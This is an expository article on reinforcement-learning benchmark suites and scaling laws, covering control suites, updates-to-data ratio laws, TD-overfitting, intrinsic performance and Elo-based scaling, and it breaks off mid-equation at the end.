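# Benchmarks for scaling studies in reinforcement learning: the limits of narrow task suites, and how to test transfer, composition and distribution shift

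## What a scaling study in reinforcement learning is, and what it is run on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions that earn a high numerical reward. A scaling study measures how the agent's performance changes when researchers give it more computation, more experience or a larger neural network. They then fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the trend and use it to predict the results of training runs that are too expensive to try first. Many of these studies use benchmark suites, which are fixed collections of tasks with a common scoring rule. In these, a simulated robot learns one task and is tested on that same task. What a scaling law describes therefore depends a good deal on what the simulators contain and how the test works.

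### Agent, environment and return

One example is the half-cheetah, a simulated two-dimensional running robot. *Half Cheetah*, a documentation page from the Farama Foundation, which maintains one version of the robot, lists nine body parts and eight joints, six of which the agent controls. Every twentieth of a simulated second, the agent receives an observation of 17 numbers that give the positions and velocities of the body parts. It then outputs an action of six numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques on the joints. The physics engine MuJoCo computes how the body moves, and the agent receives a reward for forward movement.

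The usual formal description of this loop is a Markov decision process. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) gives it six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the cheetah, a state is the position and velocity of every body part, the transition rule is the physics, and the starting state is a standard pose with a little random noise. In many real problems the agent observes only part of the state, but the control suites mostly avoid that difficulty. In every task but one of *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a single default observation is designed to be enough to recover the whole state.

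A policy, written π(a|s), is the agent's rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards in an episode, and learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

In the Control Suite's version of the cheetah, the reward at each step is the forward speed in metres per second divided by 10, limited to the range 0 to 1. A cheetah that holds 5 metres per second earns 0.5 per step, or 500 over the standard episode of 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and the same run has a discounted return close to 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. Researchers train agents on the discounted return but report the undiscounted one. The Farama version doesn't cap the reward for speed and subtracts a penalty for large torques, so cheetah scores from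 the two suites are not on the same scale.

The cheetah's episode has no failure condition and ends only at a time limit. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, call this truncation, and reserve "termination" for an ending that depends on the state, such as a fall or a finish line. After a termination there is no future reward to count, but after a truncation the learning algorithm should still estimate the reward the agent would have received had the episode continued. If a racing agent's program treats the time limit as a finish line, the agent has no reason to avoid a crash one step later.

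Learning methods fall into a few families:

- Value-based methods train a network to estimate the return that follows each action, by moving its estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and they favour actions with high estimates.
- Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, so that actions become more probable when a better return than expected followed them.
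- Model-based methods learn to predict what the environment will do, and then plan with that model or practise inside it.

### The standard suites

Four suites recur in work on continuous control, the class of tasks in which actions are real numbers such as torques.

| Suite | Tasks | Bodies | Observations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo tasks of OpenAI Gym | 11 | Poles on carts, arms, planar runners, a swimmer, a four-legged "ant", a humanoid | Mainly positions and velocities | Differs by task; for the cheetah, speed minus a torque cost |
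| DeepMind Control Suite (2018) | 28 for benchmarking | 14 physical models, from a pendulum to a humanoid | Positions, velocities and touch, or camera images | Between 0 and 1 at every step; sometimes only 0 or 1 |
| Meta-World | 50 | One Sawyer robot arm | State of the arm and objects; the goal as well in multi-task training | Dense, with guidance at each stage; the reported score is the success rate |
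| HumanoidBench | 27 | Unitree H1 humanoid with two dexterous hands | 151 numbers for the robot, plus the state of objects | Dense, with sparse bonuses for subtasks |

The Gym tasks are the oldest. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues released them in a toolkit with a common interface, described in *OpenAI Gym* (2016), and the Farama Foundation now maintains its successor, Gymnasium. According to the foundation's *MuJoCo* page, the only randomness in these environments is noise in the starting state. The robot models date from about 2012. The foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* describes them as unrealistic and says that TD3 and SAC, two algorithms that learn value estimates, can solve even the most complex tasks.

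The Control Suite has a tidier design, since its tasks share a reward range and researchers can average scores across them. Tassa and colleagues ran several learning agents on every candidate task and included a task in the benchmark set only if at least one agent solved it. They put the tasks that no agent solved into a separate "extra" set. Maximum scores on the benchmark set were therefore within reach of existing agents from the start, which limits how much improvement a scaling study can measure.

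*dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) later added harder bodies to the suite, a quadruped with 12 actuators and a dog with 38. The suite is still widely used. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), for example, includes 39 of its tasks, with observations of 3 to 223 numbers and actions of 1 to 38. But *V-Simba* (2026) leaves out the easy group of tasks because of their low difficulty. This is a sign of saturation, which occurs when the best methods all score too high for a benchmark to separate them.

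*Meta-World* (2019) introduced 50 manipulation tasks that share structure, including closing a door, opening a drawer, and picking up an object and placing it. McLean and colleagues later found that researchers were using two different sets of reward functions under the same name. On the pick-and-place task, the older set gives up to about 1,200 per step and the newer set at most 10. On the ten-task version, an algorithm called PaCo succeeded 26.2% of the time when trained with the older rewards and 73.6% with the newer ones. A scaling curve that mixed results from the two sets would reflect differences in the reward code as much as differences between the agents.

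HumanoidBench is the hardest of the four. In *HumanoidBench*, Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024) set 12 locomotion tasks and 15 manipulation tasks, from walking to unloading a truck, for a robot with 61 actuators. They tested four algorithms: the model-based DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, the value-based SAC and the policy-gradient method PPO. All four fell below the success threshold on most tasks, and even walking took many training steps to learn. *TDMPBC* (2025) instead counts 31 tasks in the suite, 14 for locomotion and 17 for manipulation, so a reported HumanoidBench average needs a list of the tasks it covers.

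### Testing where the agent trained

In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, benchmark organisers can hide the answers to a test set. Brockman and colleagues explained that Gym has no equivalent because measuring generalisation would have meant running every user's code on a collection of unseen environments, which would have taken a great deal of computation. Instead, they asked users to publish their code and a write-up so that peers could judge whether an algorithm had overfitted to the task. They wrote that the tasks were "meant to be solved from scratch".

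The Control Suite's baselines follow the usual protocol. Tassa and colleagues trained an agent on one task, using the algorithm DDPG. After every 100,000 steps, they ran it for ten episodes of the same task, without the random noise it used for exploration, and recorded the return. They repeated the training from 15 seeds, the random starting points of a run. Training and test episodes differ only in the starting pose and, in some tasks, the position of a target. The designers varied the starting state in every task to prevent memorised solutions, but a score of 900 on the cheetah task still measures performance only with the body, ground and reward that the agent trained on at length.

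*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes evaluating agents by their training return as standard practice. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this problem "training on the test set".

Some benchmarks do separate what the agent trains on from what it is tested on. In Meta-World's MT10 and MT50, the agent trains and is tested on the same 10 or 50 tasks, but in ML10 and ML45 it trains on 10 or 45 tasks and then has to adapt to five held-out ones. Procgen is a suite of video games whose levels are generated by a program. The protocol in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) allows 500 training levels per game and tests the agent on unseen levels with no further learning. The new levels still belong to the same game, with the same controls and goal.

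### What researchers want from a scaling law

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, set out three questions that someone with a fixed computing budget needs to answer before a large run: how good the result can be, how to split the budget (for example, between a larger model and more experience), and which settings, such as the learning rate, to use. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, instead split computation between model size and the updates-to-data ratio, which is the number of learning updates per step of experience.

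The formula is very often a power law, y = aCᵈ, where C is the computing budget and a and d are constants that researchers fit to small runs. If d is 0.5, a budget 100 times larger makes y 10 times larger, whatever the starting point. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relation is a straight line with slope d, which is easy to extend beyond the data, even further than the data justify. Zheng and colleagues found that the best model size for Starpilot, a Procgen game, grows with an exponent of 0.44. With ten times the computation, the best model is therefore about 2.8 times as large. Their budget is model size multiplied by the amount of experience, so the amount of experience grows by a factor of about 3.6.

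Scaling laws are attractive mostly because large training runs are slow and expensive. A single run can take weeks or months, as Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, so researchers want to catch a bad learning rate before it starts. If a law holds, they can also use it to predict what a larger run should achieve before they pay for it, and a large departure from the prediction is a warning that something has changed. Zheng and colleagues tested their law's predictions first at ten times the largest budget used to fit it, and then in a run at a hundred times that budget.

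Scaling studies also use the standard simulated suites because they require many training runs, and these environments run fast and need little compute. To find good settings in each of their two games, Zheng and colleagues tried 7 budgets, 7 learning rates, 7 batch sizes and 4 model sizes, which makes 1,372 combinations per game before any are repeated with different seeds. Rybkin and colleagues covered 12 tasks from three simulated suites, but only one from the suite that needed the most compute.

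None of this guarantees that a scaling law exists. A language model learns from a fixed body of text, whereas an agent's experience changes as its policy changes. Rybkin and colleagues leave open whether their power laws have any theoretical basis, and Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary environments.

### Tasks, environments, domains and the open world

To test whether a scaling law holds elsewhere, researchers have to define "elsewhere", but papers use the relevant terms loosely. Gym calls each of its tasks an "environment". In the Control Suite, a "domain" is a single physical model, such as the cheetah, while *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* counts the whole Control Suite as one of its four "task domains".

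A stricter usage distinguishes tasks, environments and domains. A task is a goal or reward within an environment whose rules stay the same. For example, running forwards, running backwards and jumping are three tasks for a simulated cheetah. An environment is the set of rules that determine what the agent can observe and do, and how the world responds, so replacing the cheetah's body with a dog's or making the floor icy creates a new environment. A domain is a family of environments that share a simulator, an interface and a kind of problem. Moving from the cheetah to a video game therefore changes the domain, whereas moving from the cheetah to the dog changes only the environment.

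The designers of the cheetah task chose the body, ground and reward before training began. Machine-learning researchers call the general premise the closed-world assumption. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) defines it as the assumption that whatever a system meets in testing or deployment already appeared in training. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, add that under this assumption the environment is stationary and the model stays fixed after deployment.

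In an open-world setting, the goals, objects and rules are not fixed in advance. Much open-world research concerns classifiers that encounter unfamiliar categories, but an agent can also encounter unfamiliar physics or a new definition of success. A household robot may find a latch it has never handled, a wet floor and an owner who wants the cupboard emptied in a different order. Benchmarks for generalisation cover only part of this range, because most are video games or robotics tasks, according to the survey in *Building2Building* (2026).

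An agent in such a setting needs several abilities that a score on the training task does not measure. Transfer is how training in some tasks, environments or domains affects performance or learning speed in another. Composition is solving new combinations of familiar parts. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), the benchmark CompoSuite tests this with held-out combinations of robot, object, objective and obstacle. Distribution shift is a difference between training conditions and conditions of use. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) built a benchmark around it because agents so often fail outside the environment they trained in.

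## How scaling laws are fitted on continuous-control suites

Two studies from 2025 fit scaling laws on the standard control suites, but only to predict how much experience and computation an agent needs to reach a chosen return on the task it trains on. Rybkin and colleagues worked out the procedure for agents with a fixed model size. Fu and colleagues, a team of seven that includes six of the earlier authors, extended it to models of different sizes. Both teams fix the return and predict the resources because returns can rise unevenly and their scale depends on how the reward is defined. Zheng and colleagues avoid the same difficulty by replacing returns with Elo ratings.

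### Trading updates for experience

All the agents in the two studies are value-based. Each has a critic, a network that estimates returns and learns from a replay buffer of past experience. Each update draws a random batch of stored steps and compares the critic's estimate Q(s,a) with a target, r + γQ̄(s′,a′), where r is the reward received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and Q̄ is a copy of the critic that lags behind the original. The update adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference, called the temporal-difference error, or TD-error. Because the targets depend on the critic's own earlier estimates, a poor critic also learns from poor targets.

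Both studies write the updates-to-data ratio as σ. At σ = 8 the agent updates its critic eight times for every new step, and at σ = 1/1,024 it collects 1,024 steps for each update. With a higher σ, the agent learns more from each step but needs more computation, so researchers can adjust σ to trade off data against computation.

Rybkin and colleagues fitted their laws separately on three suites, using a different algorithm on each. SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) is a standard method with a small network, while BRO (Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic) has a larger, more modern one. PQL (Parallel Q-Learning) suits Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors and can produce billions of steps quickly.

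| Suite | Algorithm | Tasks | Model parameters | σ in the main sweep | Batch-size exponent | Learning-rate exponent | Data exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite | BRO | 7 | 4.9 million | 1 to 8 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI Gym | SAC | 4 | 150,000 | 1 to 8 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Isaac Gym | PQL | 1 | 2 million | 1/65,536 to 1/1,024 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.87 |

### Batch size and learning rate

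If researchers raise σ and change nothing else, the agent often gets worse. Rybkin and colleagues therefore began by finding good settings for each σ. They swept over batch sizes, from 32 to 512 on the Control Suite, and over learning rates, which set how far each update moves the critic's weights. The best setting was the one that reached the target return with the least experience. Since luck can decide a close contest between settings, they resampled the seeds 100 times, picked a winner each time and averaged the winners. They then fitted two power laws:

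B(σ) = (β_B/σ)^α_B and η(σ) = (β_η/σ)^α_η

B is the batch size, η is the learning rate, and the β and α terms are fitted constants. The batch size and learning rate both shrink as σ grows. For the Control Suite's cheetah, the rule gives a batch size of 560 and a learning rate of 0.000625 at σ = 1, and a batch size of 208 and a learning rate of 0.000366 at σ = 8.

The smaller batch counteracts a form of overfitting. Over a long run, the critic trains on each stored step about σ × B times. With a constant batch of 560, that number would rise from 560 at σ = 1 to 4,480 at σ = 8. Under the fitted rule, it roughly triples, to 1,664. The smaller learning rate addresses plasticity loss, in which a network gradually loses the ability to fit new targets. Earlier researchers had linked plasticity loss to many updates and to large weights, and Rybkin and colleagues found that weights grew with the learning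 rate.

In supervised learning, the best batch size and learning rate usually depend on each other. Rybkin and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.04 between them here, so researchers can sweep them separately. They also report that both correlate with σ, at −0.40 for batch size and −0.46 for learning rate. They call this dependence strong, though the figures look moderate.

The fits share one exponent across all the tasks of a suite but give each task its own constant, and these constants differ a lot. At σ = 1, the rule gives a batch size of 128 for the task where a simulated dog has to stand and 608 for the one where a finger spins an object. Someone with a new task could reuse the exponent but would still need some runs on that task to fit the constant.

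### The data law and the compute law

Once the settings are chosen, researchers measure how much experience each run needs. Rybkin and colleagues rescaled returns so that 1,000 is an optimal score, equivalent to a return of 8,500 for Gym's cheetah. They averaged over seeds and used isotonic regression to replace each learning curve with the closest curve that never falls. Then they recorded the step at which the curve first reached the target, for example 800. A run that reaches 800 and later collapses counts the same as one that stays there, so the laws predict how much experience a run needs to reach a score, but not whether it will maintain it.

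The amount of experience needed follows this law:

D(σ) = D_min + (β/σ)^α

D_min is the minimum experience required, however many extra updates are made. Extra updates shrink the second term, and α sets how fast. On the Control Suite, the fitted D_min ranges from 24,000 steps for swinging up a pole on a cart to 380,000 for making a humanoid stand.

The compute law follows from counting operations:

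C(σ) = 10·N·B(σ)·σ·D(σ)

The agent makes σ·D(σ) updates, each on B(σ) examples. Each example takes about 10 operations per critic parameter, of which there are N: three forward passes at 2 operations each and one backward pass at 4. The count leaves out the network that chooses the actions, on the grounds that it needs only one update per step of experience. By the same count, that network takes 12 operations per parameter for each example. At σ = 1 it would require slightly more computation than the critic, so the law understates total computation most when σ is low.

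Substituting the rules for B and D makes compute a sum of two power laws, one proportional to σ^(1−α_B) and the other to σ^(1−α−α_B). On the Control Suite the exponents are 0.53 and −0.21, so the first term rises with σ and the second falls. Below a certain ratio, updating less often therefore no longer reduces total compute, because the agent needs so much more experience.

Increasing σ reduces the experience needed but requires more compute, and this trade is better on Gym than on the Control Suite. According to the published coefficients, going from σ = 1 to σ = 8 on the Control Suite reduces the experience needed by about 28% and multiplies compute by 2.2. On Gym, the same change reduces it by about 55% and multiplies compute by 1.8. A researcher with results from only one of these suites would misjudge the benefit of extra updates on the other.

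### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose D_min = 100,000 steps, α = 0.5 and β = 4 × 10¹⁰. The square root of β is 200,000, so the data law becomes

D(σ) = 100,000 + 200,000/√σ

With a fixed batch size, compute is proportional to the number of updates, σ × D(σ).

| σ | Steps needed | Updates needed | Compute relative to σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 1 |
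| 4 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 150,000 | 2,400,000 | 8 |

Raising σ from 1 to 4 saves 100,000 steps but takes 500,000 extra updates. Raising it from 4 to 16 saves only 50,000 more steps and takes another 1.6 million updates. No value of σ brings the agent below 100,000 steps. The compute needed at high σ depends heavily on the batch rule. If batch size fell in proportion to 1/√σ, compute at σ = 1, 4 and 16 would be in the ratio 1 : 1.3 : 2.

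### The data-compute frontier and the best ratio for a budget

Each σ gives one pair of numbers, the experience and the computation needed to reach the target. When plotted, these pairs trace a curve that Rybkin and colleagues call a Pareto frontier, along which an agent can use less of one resource only by using more of the other. A team with limited computation picks the largest σ that stays within its compute limit, and the curve gives the experience it will need. A team with limited experience, such as one with a slow simulator, picks the smallest σ that stays within its data limit. In the invented example, a limit of 200,000 steps means σ = 4.

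When computation and experience both take money or time, a single budget can combine them, F = C + δD, where δ is the number of units of computation that one step of experience counts as. Suppose each update in the example uses 1 unit. If a step also counts as 1 unit, σ = 1 needs the smallest budget of the three options, at 600,000 units. If a step counts as 10, σ = 4 needs the least, at 2.8 million units, compared with 3.3 million for σ = 1 and 3.9 million for σ = 16. At 100 units per step, σ = 16 needs the least. The best ratio therefore depends on the simulator's speed as well as on the learning algorithm.

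Rybkin and colleagues set δ to imitate running time. Their value for the Control Suite is 10¹⁰ operations per step, and for Isaac Gym, where experience is very cheap, it is 10⁴. They then drew a frontier for each of several target returns and found the cheapest point on each one. The best ratio again followed a power law:

σ*(F) = (β_σ/F)^α_σ

The exponent α_σ is 0.53 on the Control Suite and Gym and 0.57 on Isaac Gym. At 0.53, σ should be about 3.4 times smaller when the budget is ten times larger. As the budget and the target return grow, the agent should therefore make fewer updates per step and put a larger share of its resources into new experience. The coefficients listed for the Control Suite and Gym are identical, which is odd given how much the two data laws differ, and may be a mistake.

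### How far the predictions were tested

Rybkin and colleagues tested the frontier on Gym. They left out two values of σ, either the two that needed the most compute or the two that needed the most data, fitted the data law to the rest and predicted the missing points. In the conference version of the study, they report an error of 7.8% when extrapolating to larger compute and 10.6% when extrapolating to larger data.

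These errors are small, but the predictions extrapolate much less far than those of Zheng and colleagues. According to the published Gym coefficients, the held-out runs needed less than twice the highest computation of any run in the fit, or about twice the highest amount of experience. The Gym curve is also based on few points. The researchers had five values of σ for that suite, so leaving out two would leave three points to fit three constants.

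They tested the budget law on all three suites by leaving out the two largest budgets, and showed the match on a graph but gave no error figure. On the Control Suite they also excluded the runs at σ = 8, because BRO periodically resets its network and the return drops after each reset. For the batch and learning-rate rules, they compared the predicted settings with settings tuned at σ = 2 and reused everywhere, which they describe as typical practice. The predicted settings did better at other values of σ, especially high ones. This is probably the most useful result for experimenters, since comparing values of σ without retuning makes high values look worse than they are.

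### Letting the model size vary

Another way to use more computation is to enlarge the critic. A processor can do much of the added work in parallel, whereas extra updates have to run one after another and so take longer. To find the best division of computation between the two, Fu and colleagues varied the width of the critic's layers from 256 to 4,096 units, using BRO and, on two tasks, also a newer architecture called SimbaV2. They kept the depth fixed because earlier work had found width more effective.

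They first needed a new batch-size rule, and while looking for one they found an unexpected kind of overfitting. To detect it, they periodically ran the agent in a second copy of the environment with a different seed, and kept those steps out of the critic's training data. On a humanoid crawling task, larger batches lowered the TD-error on the training data at every model size. On the held-out steps, larger batches left the error flat or raised it for critics 256 or 512 units wide. Wider critics could use much larger batches before their held-out error levelled off or rose.

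Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model has enough capacity to memorise its training data, because here the larger critics had lower errors on both sets of data. They explain that a small critic has to use the same features for many different situations, so an update that improves its estimate for one situation disturbs its estimates for others. The lagging copy then takes on the disturbed estimates and uses them to produce targets. They say a large batch makes this worse because its updates move the critic more precisely towards the current targets, even when those are bad. A small batch gives noisier updates, so the critic fits the errors less closely.

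To test this, they trained an extra "passive" critic to match the main critic's targets without influencing those targets or the agent's behaviour. When the main critic was 512 units wide, the passive critic had a high held-out error at any width, and widening it to 2,048 units helped only slightly. When the main critic was 2,048 units wide, even a 512-unit passive critic matched the targets quite well. The problem therefore seems to come mostly from the targets that a small critic produces, and much less from its ability to fit them.

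This is decent evidence for the mechanism, but a low TD-error means only that a critic's predictions are close to targets built from its own estimates, which can still be far from the true return. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier attempts to measure overfitting in this kind of learning gave mixed results.

The resulting rule for the batch size is

B(σ,N) = (a_B/σ^α_B) × 1/(1 + b_B·N^(−β_B))

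The recommended batch size shrinks as σ rises, as before, and grows with model size N up to a ceiling. Because the rule separates into a part for σ and a part for N, researchers can run two small grids of experiments instead of one large three-way grid. The rule's average error is 48.9%, compared with 55.1% for a plain log-linear fit. An error this large is tolerable because many batch sizes work about equally well. Training takes about 18% more experience with a batch two to four times the recommended size, and 52% more with one between a sixteenth and an eighth of the recommended size.

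The new data law adds a term for model size:

D(σ,N) = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

Fu and colleagues take compute to be proportional to σ·N·D, so for a given amount of experience D, a 1% increase in σ adds as much compute as a 1% increase in N. At the best split, both increases must also save the same amount of experience, since otherwise shifting compute from one to the other would reduce the experience needed. This gives the condition α(a/σ)^α = β(b/N)^β, so the best model size N is proportional to σ^(α/β).

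Fu and colleagues leave the batch size out of this count because a processor can handle the examples in a batch in parallel. Rybkin and colleagues had included it. On the crawling task at σ = 1, the fitted rule raises the batch from about 305 to 860 when the model grows from 2.3 million to 9.2 million parameters. The operations per update therefore rise about elevenfold, while the count that omits batch size rises only fourfold. Fu and colleagues' term "compute-optimal" is thus closer to meaning optimal in running time on hardware with spare parallel capacity.

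With the same amount of computation, raising σ alone took 26% more experience on average than the fitted combination of σ and model size, and enlarging the model alone took 11% more. The practical advice is to enlarge the model and raise σ mildly.

The data law's average error over four tasks was 10.0% on the settings used for the fit, 14.9% on settings the researchers call interpolated and 18.0% on extrapolated ones. The extrapolated settings went up to σ = 16 and a width of 4,096, each twice the largest value in the fit. The interpolated set included σ = 12, which also lies outside the fitted range of 1 to 8. On the humanoid-standing task, they didn't try the widest critic because a width of 2,048 had already done worse than 1,024 at low σ. The law can't represent that result, because in its formula a larger model always needs less experience.

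Predicting the best settings for a combined budget of data and compute was harder. Total experience and total computation followed power laws in the budget. In the main text, Fu and colleagues also describe the best σ and the best model size as power laws, with a spread that varies by task. In an appendix, however, they call these two settings unpredictable, which they confirmed on the crawling task with at least 50 seeds for every combination. They also found that many combinations need nearly the same budget, so the two statements are compatible. A researcher can therefore forecast fairly well how much data and compute a run needs without knowing exactly which settings are best.

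### The tasks behind each law

Many of the fits pool tasks, so they provide less evidence than the task counts suggest. Rybkin and colleagues averaged over the tasks in each suite to draw their frontiers for the Control Suite and Gym. They first divided each task's data needs by that task's median, which removes differences in difficulty, such as between a cart and a humanoid, and leaves a common shape. The one Isaac Gym task, in which a robot arm pushes an object, needed no averaging.

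Fu and colleagues used 17 tasks but ran the full grid of batch sizes, model sizes and update-to-data ratios (σ) on only four, three from HumanoidBench and one from the Control Suite. They fitted each of these four separately. For the other 13, all from the Control Suite, they reused results from BRO's developers. Those runs all had a batch size of 128, which is wrong for many of the models according to the new rule, and in some cases a larger model or a higher σ made performance worse. Separate fits for these 13 tasks were unstable, so they either averaged the tasks within a medium and a hard group or made the tasks in each group share exponents.

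The four separate fits show differences between tasks that an average can hide. On the crawling task, α is 0.15 and β is 0.75, so doubling σ calls for a model only about 15% larger. On a standing task with the same robot, α is 2.53 and β is 0.97, so doubling σ calls for a model about six times as large. The pooling method also affects the estimate of β. For the medium group, averaging the tasks gives a β of 0.89, while fitting the same runs with exponents shared across tasks gives 1.39.

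Some of the targets were also low. Fu and colleagues set the highest target for each task at a level that 80% of the best runs for each combination of σ and model size could reach. This was 270 out of 1,000 for a running dog and 190 for a running humanoid. On those tasks the laws describe early learning, and it's an open question whether the same exponents hold as the agent learns to run well.

Equations of the same form described three suites in the earlier study and HumanoidBench in the later one, but the teams fitted new constants when they moved to a new suite. Neither team tested a law on a suite other than the one it was fitted on, or predicted the requirements of a task left out of the fit. Rybkin and colleagues changed the algorithm, the model size and the simulator together, so we can't tell from their results which of these made the exponents differ. Every run also trained and tested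 a critic on a single task, so the data don't show whether a larger model or a higher σ helps an agent on other tasks.

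## Which performance measure can be extrapolated

The laws for the updates-to-data ratio predict the resources needed to reach a chosen return. Someone planning a large run usually wants instead to predict how well the agent will perform with a given budget. That requires a performance measure that changes steadily as computation grows, and return often doesn't.

### Why return is hard to extrapolate

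A task's designer chooses the size of its rewards. In the Atari games, a standard set of old video games, a professional human player averages 12.1 points in Boxing and 69,571.3 in Private Eye, according to the reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). An average of raw scores over the two games would depend almost entirely on the Private Eye score.

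Designers also choose reward sizes to steer agents, which weakens the link between reward and skill. Craftax is a two-dimensional survival game with 65 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or defeating a zombie, and nine floors, from an open surface world down through a dungeon to a final boss. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Craftax*, describe early experiments in which every achievement earned 1 point. Agents usually died quickly when they entered the dungeon, so they learned to stay out. To draw them in, the designers sorted the achievements into four grades, from basic to very advanced, worth 1, 3, 5 and 8 points.

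Even within one game, equal gains in return can take very different amounts of learning. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of Starpilot, a shooting game in which the agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. The agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more skill to average 15 or 20, so its learning curve is uneven.

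Return can also stall while an agent is still learning, if the agent gives up one source of reward for another. Matthews and colleagues' stronger Craftax agents, for example, defeated fewer zombies as training went on, because zombies live only on the surface and the agents were spending more time underground.

### Intrinsic performance

Hilton and colleagues dealt with the uneven scale by using computation as the measure. They define an agent's intrinsic performance as the least computation that a model of any size in a chosen family needs to reach the same average return. Suppose the most efficient model in a family reaches an average return of 15 after 10¹⁶ operations. Every agent in that family that averages 15 then has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁶, including an undersized model that took 10¹⁷ operations.

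With this measure, the learning curves became regular enough to fit:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (E_c/E)^α_E

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of model parameters, E is the number of steps of experience, and the other terms are fitted constants. Hilton and colleagues fitted the equation to three Procgen games, a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. The equation held once they excluded an initial period of training.

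The equation implies that the best model size grows as a power of the computing budget. The exponent was about 0.40 to 0.65 for the Procgen games and about 0.76 for Dota 2. Zheng and colleagues' exponent for Starpilot is within the Procgen range, although they measured model size in operations per frame instead of parameters.

Intrinsic performance can therefore help researchers divide a budget, but it can't predict how good an agent will be. The most efficient agent trained with 10²⁰ operations has an intrinsic performance of 10²⁰ by definition, in any game and with any algorithm. To turn that number into a return, researchers need a curve that relates computation to return. Hilton and colleagues fitted one through the returns their agents had reached, assuming only that it never falls. Their method doesn't determine how the curve continues above the highest return observed.

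Some games have a measure that follows a simple trend, which Hilton and colleagues call a natural performance metric. In CoinRun, where the agent either collects a coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of intrinsic performance, with an exponent of −0.40 in easy mode and −0.48 in hard mode. Ten times the computation therefore divides the ratio by about 2.5 in easy mode, enough to raise a success rate from 90% to about 96%. For Dota 2 they used TrueSkill, a rating based on wins and losses. TrueSkill followed the trend at first but deviated from it at high ratings, perhaps because the models were approaching a ceiling.

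### From chess ratings to single agents

Elo ratings, which originated in chess, express differences in skill as probabilities of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, a lead R_A − R_B of 400 points means that A's odds of winning are ten to one. The Bradley–Terry model describes the same relation by giving each player a strength γ, so that A wins with probability γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B). As *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains, Elo is this strength on a logarithmic scale. If Elo rises by d points for every tenfold increase in computation, strength grows as a power law with exponent d/400.

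Researchers had found such trends in two-player games before anyone applied Elo to single agents. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The models learned with AlphaZero, an algorithm that improves by playing against itself. Between random and perfect play, their Elo ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in computation. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similar straight-line trends for Connect Four and Pentago.

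There is no general proof that learning should follow this pattern, but a simple game shows how it could arise. Two players draw random numbers, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws n numbers and the other m, each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability n/(n + m). Strength is then proportional to the number of draws. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove a corresponding result in *When Agents Slow Down*, where keeping the best of ten times as many independent attempts at a task adds exactly 400 Elo. Jones noticed that Hex agents came close to this pattern, since an agent with twice its opponent's computation won roughly two-thirds of games.

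Zheng and colleagues turned single-player games into contests by comparing two agents' results on the same levels. They trained agents on Starpilot and Craftax with A2C, a policy-gradient method that also trains a critic. At each of six budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations, they trained networks of several widths, with ten seeds per width. Their list of configurations gives 390 agents for Starpilot and 560 for Craftax.

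They set the batch size and learning rate with power laws from earlier, smaller sweeps. The batch size grew with the budget (exponents of 0.39 in Starpilot and 0.26 in Craftax), while the learning rate hardly changed. At 10¹⁷ operations, the predicted settings gave a return of 32.02 in Starpilot and 63.46 in Craftax, compared with 32.3 and 64.76 for the best settings in the grid.

Zheng and colleagues reserved 1,024 levels of each game for testing and compared every pair of agents on them. The agent with the higher return on a level won it, and a tie gave each half a win. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the table of win rates and shifted the ratings so that an agent acting at random had a rating of zero. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to the relation between Elo and the logarithm of model size, and took its peak as the best performance available. The performance law is a straight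 line through the peaks for budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷:

Elo = d·log₁₀(C) + a

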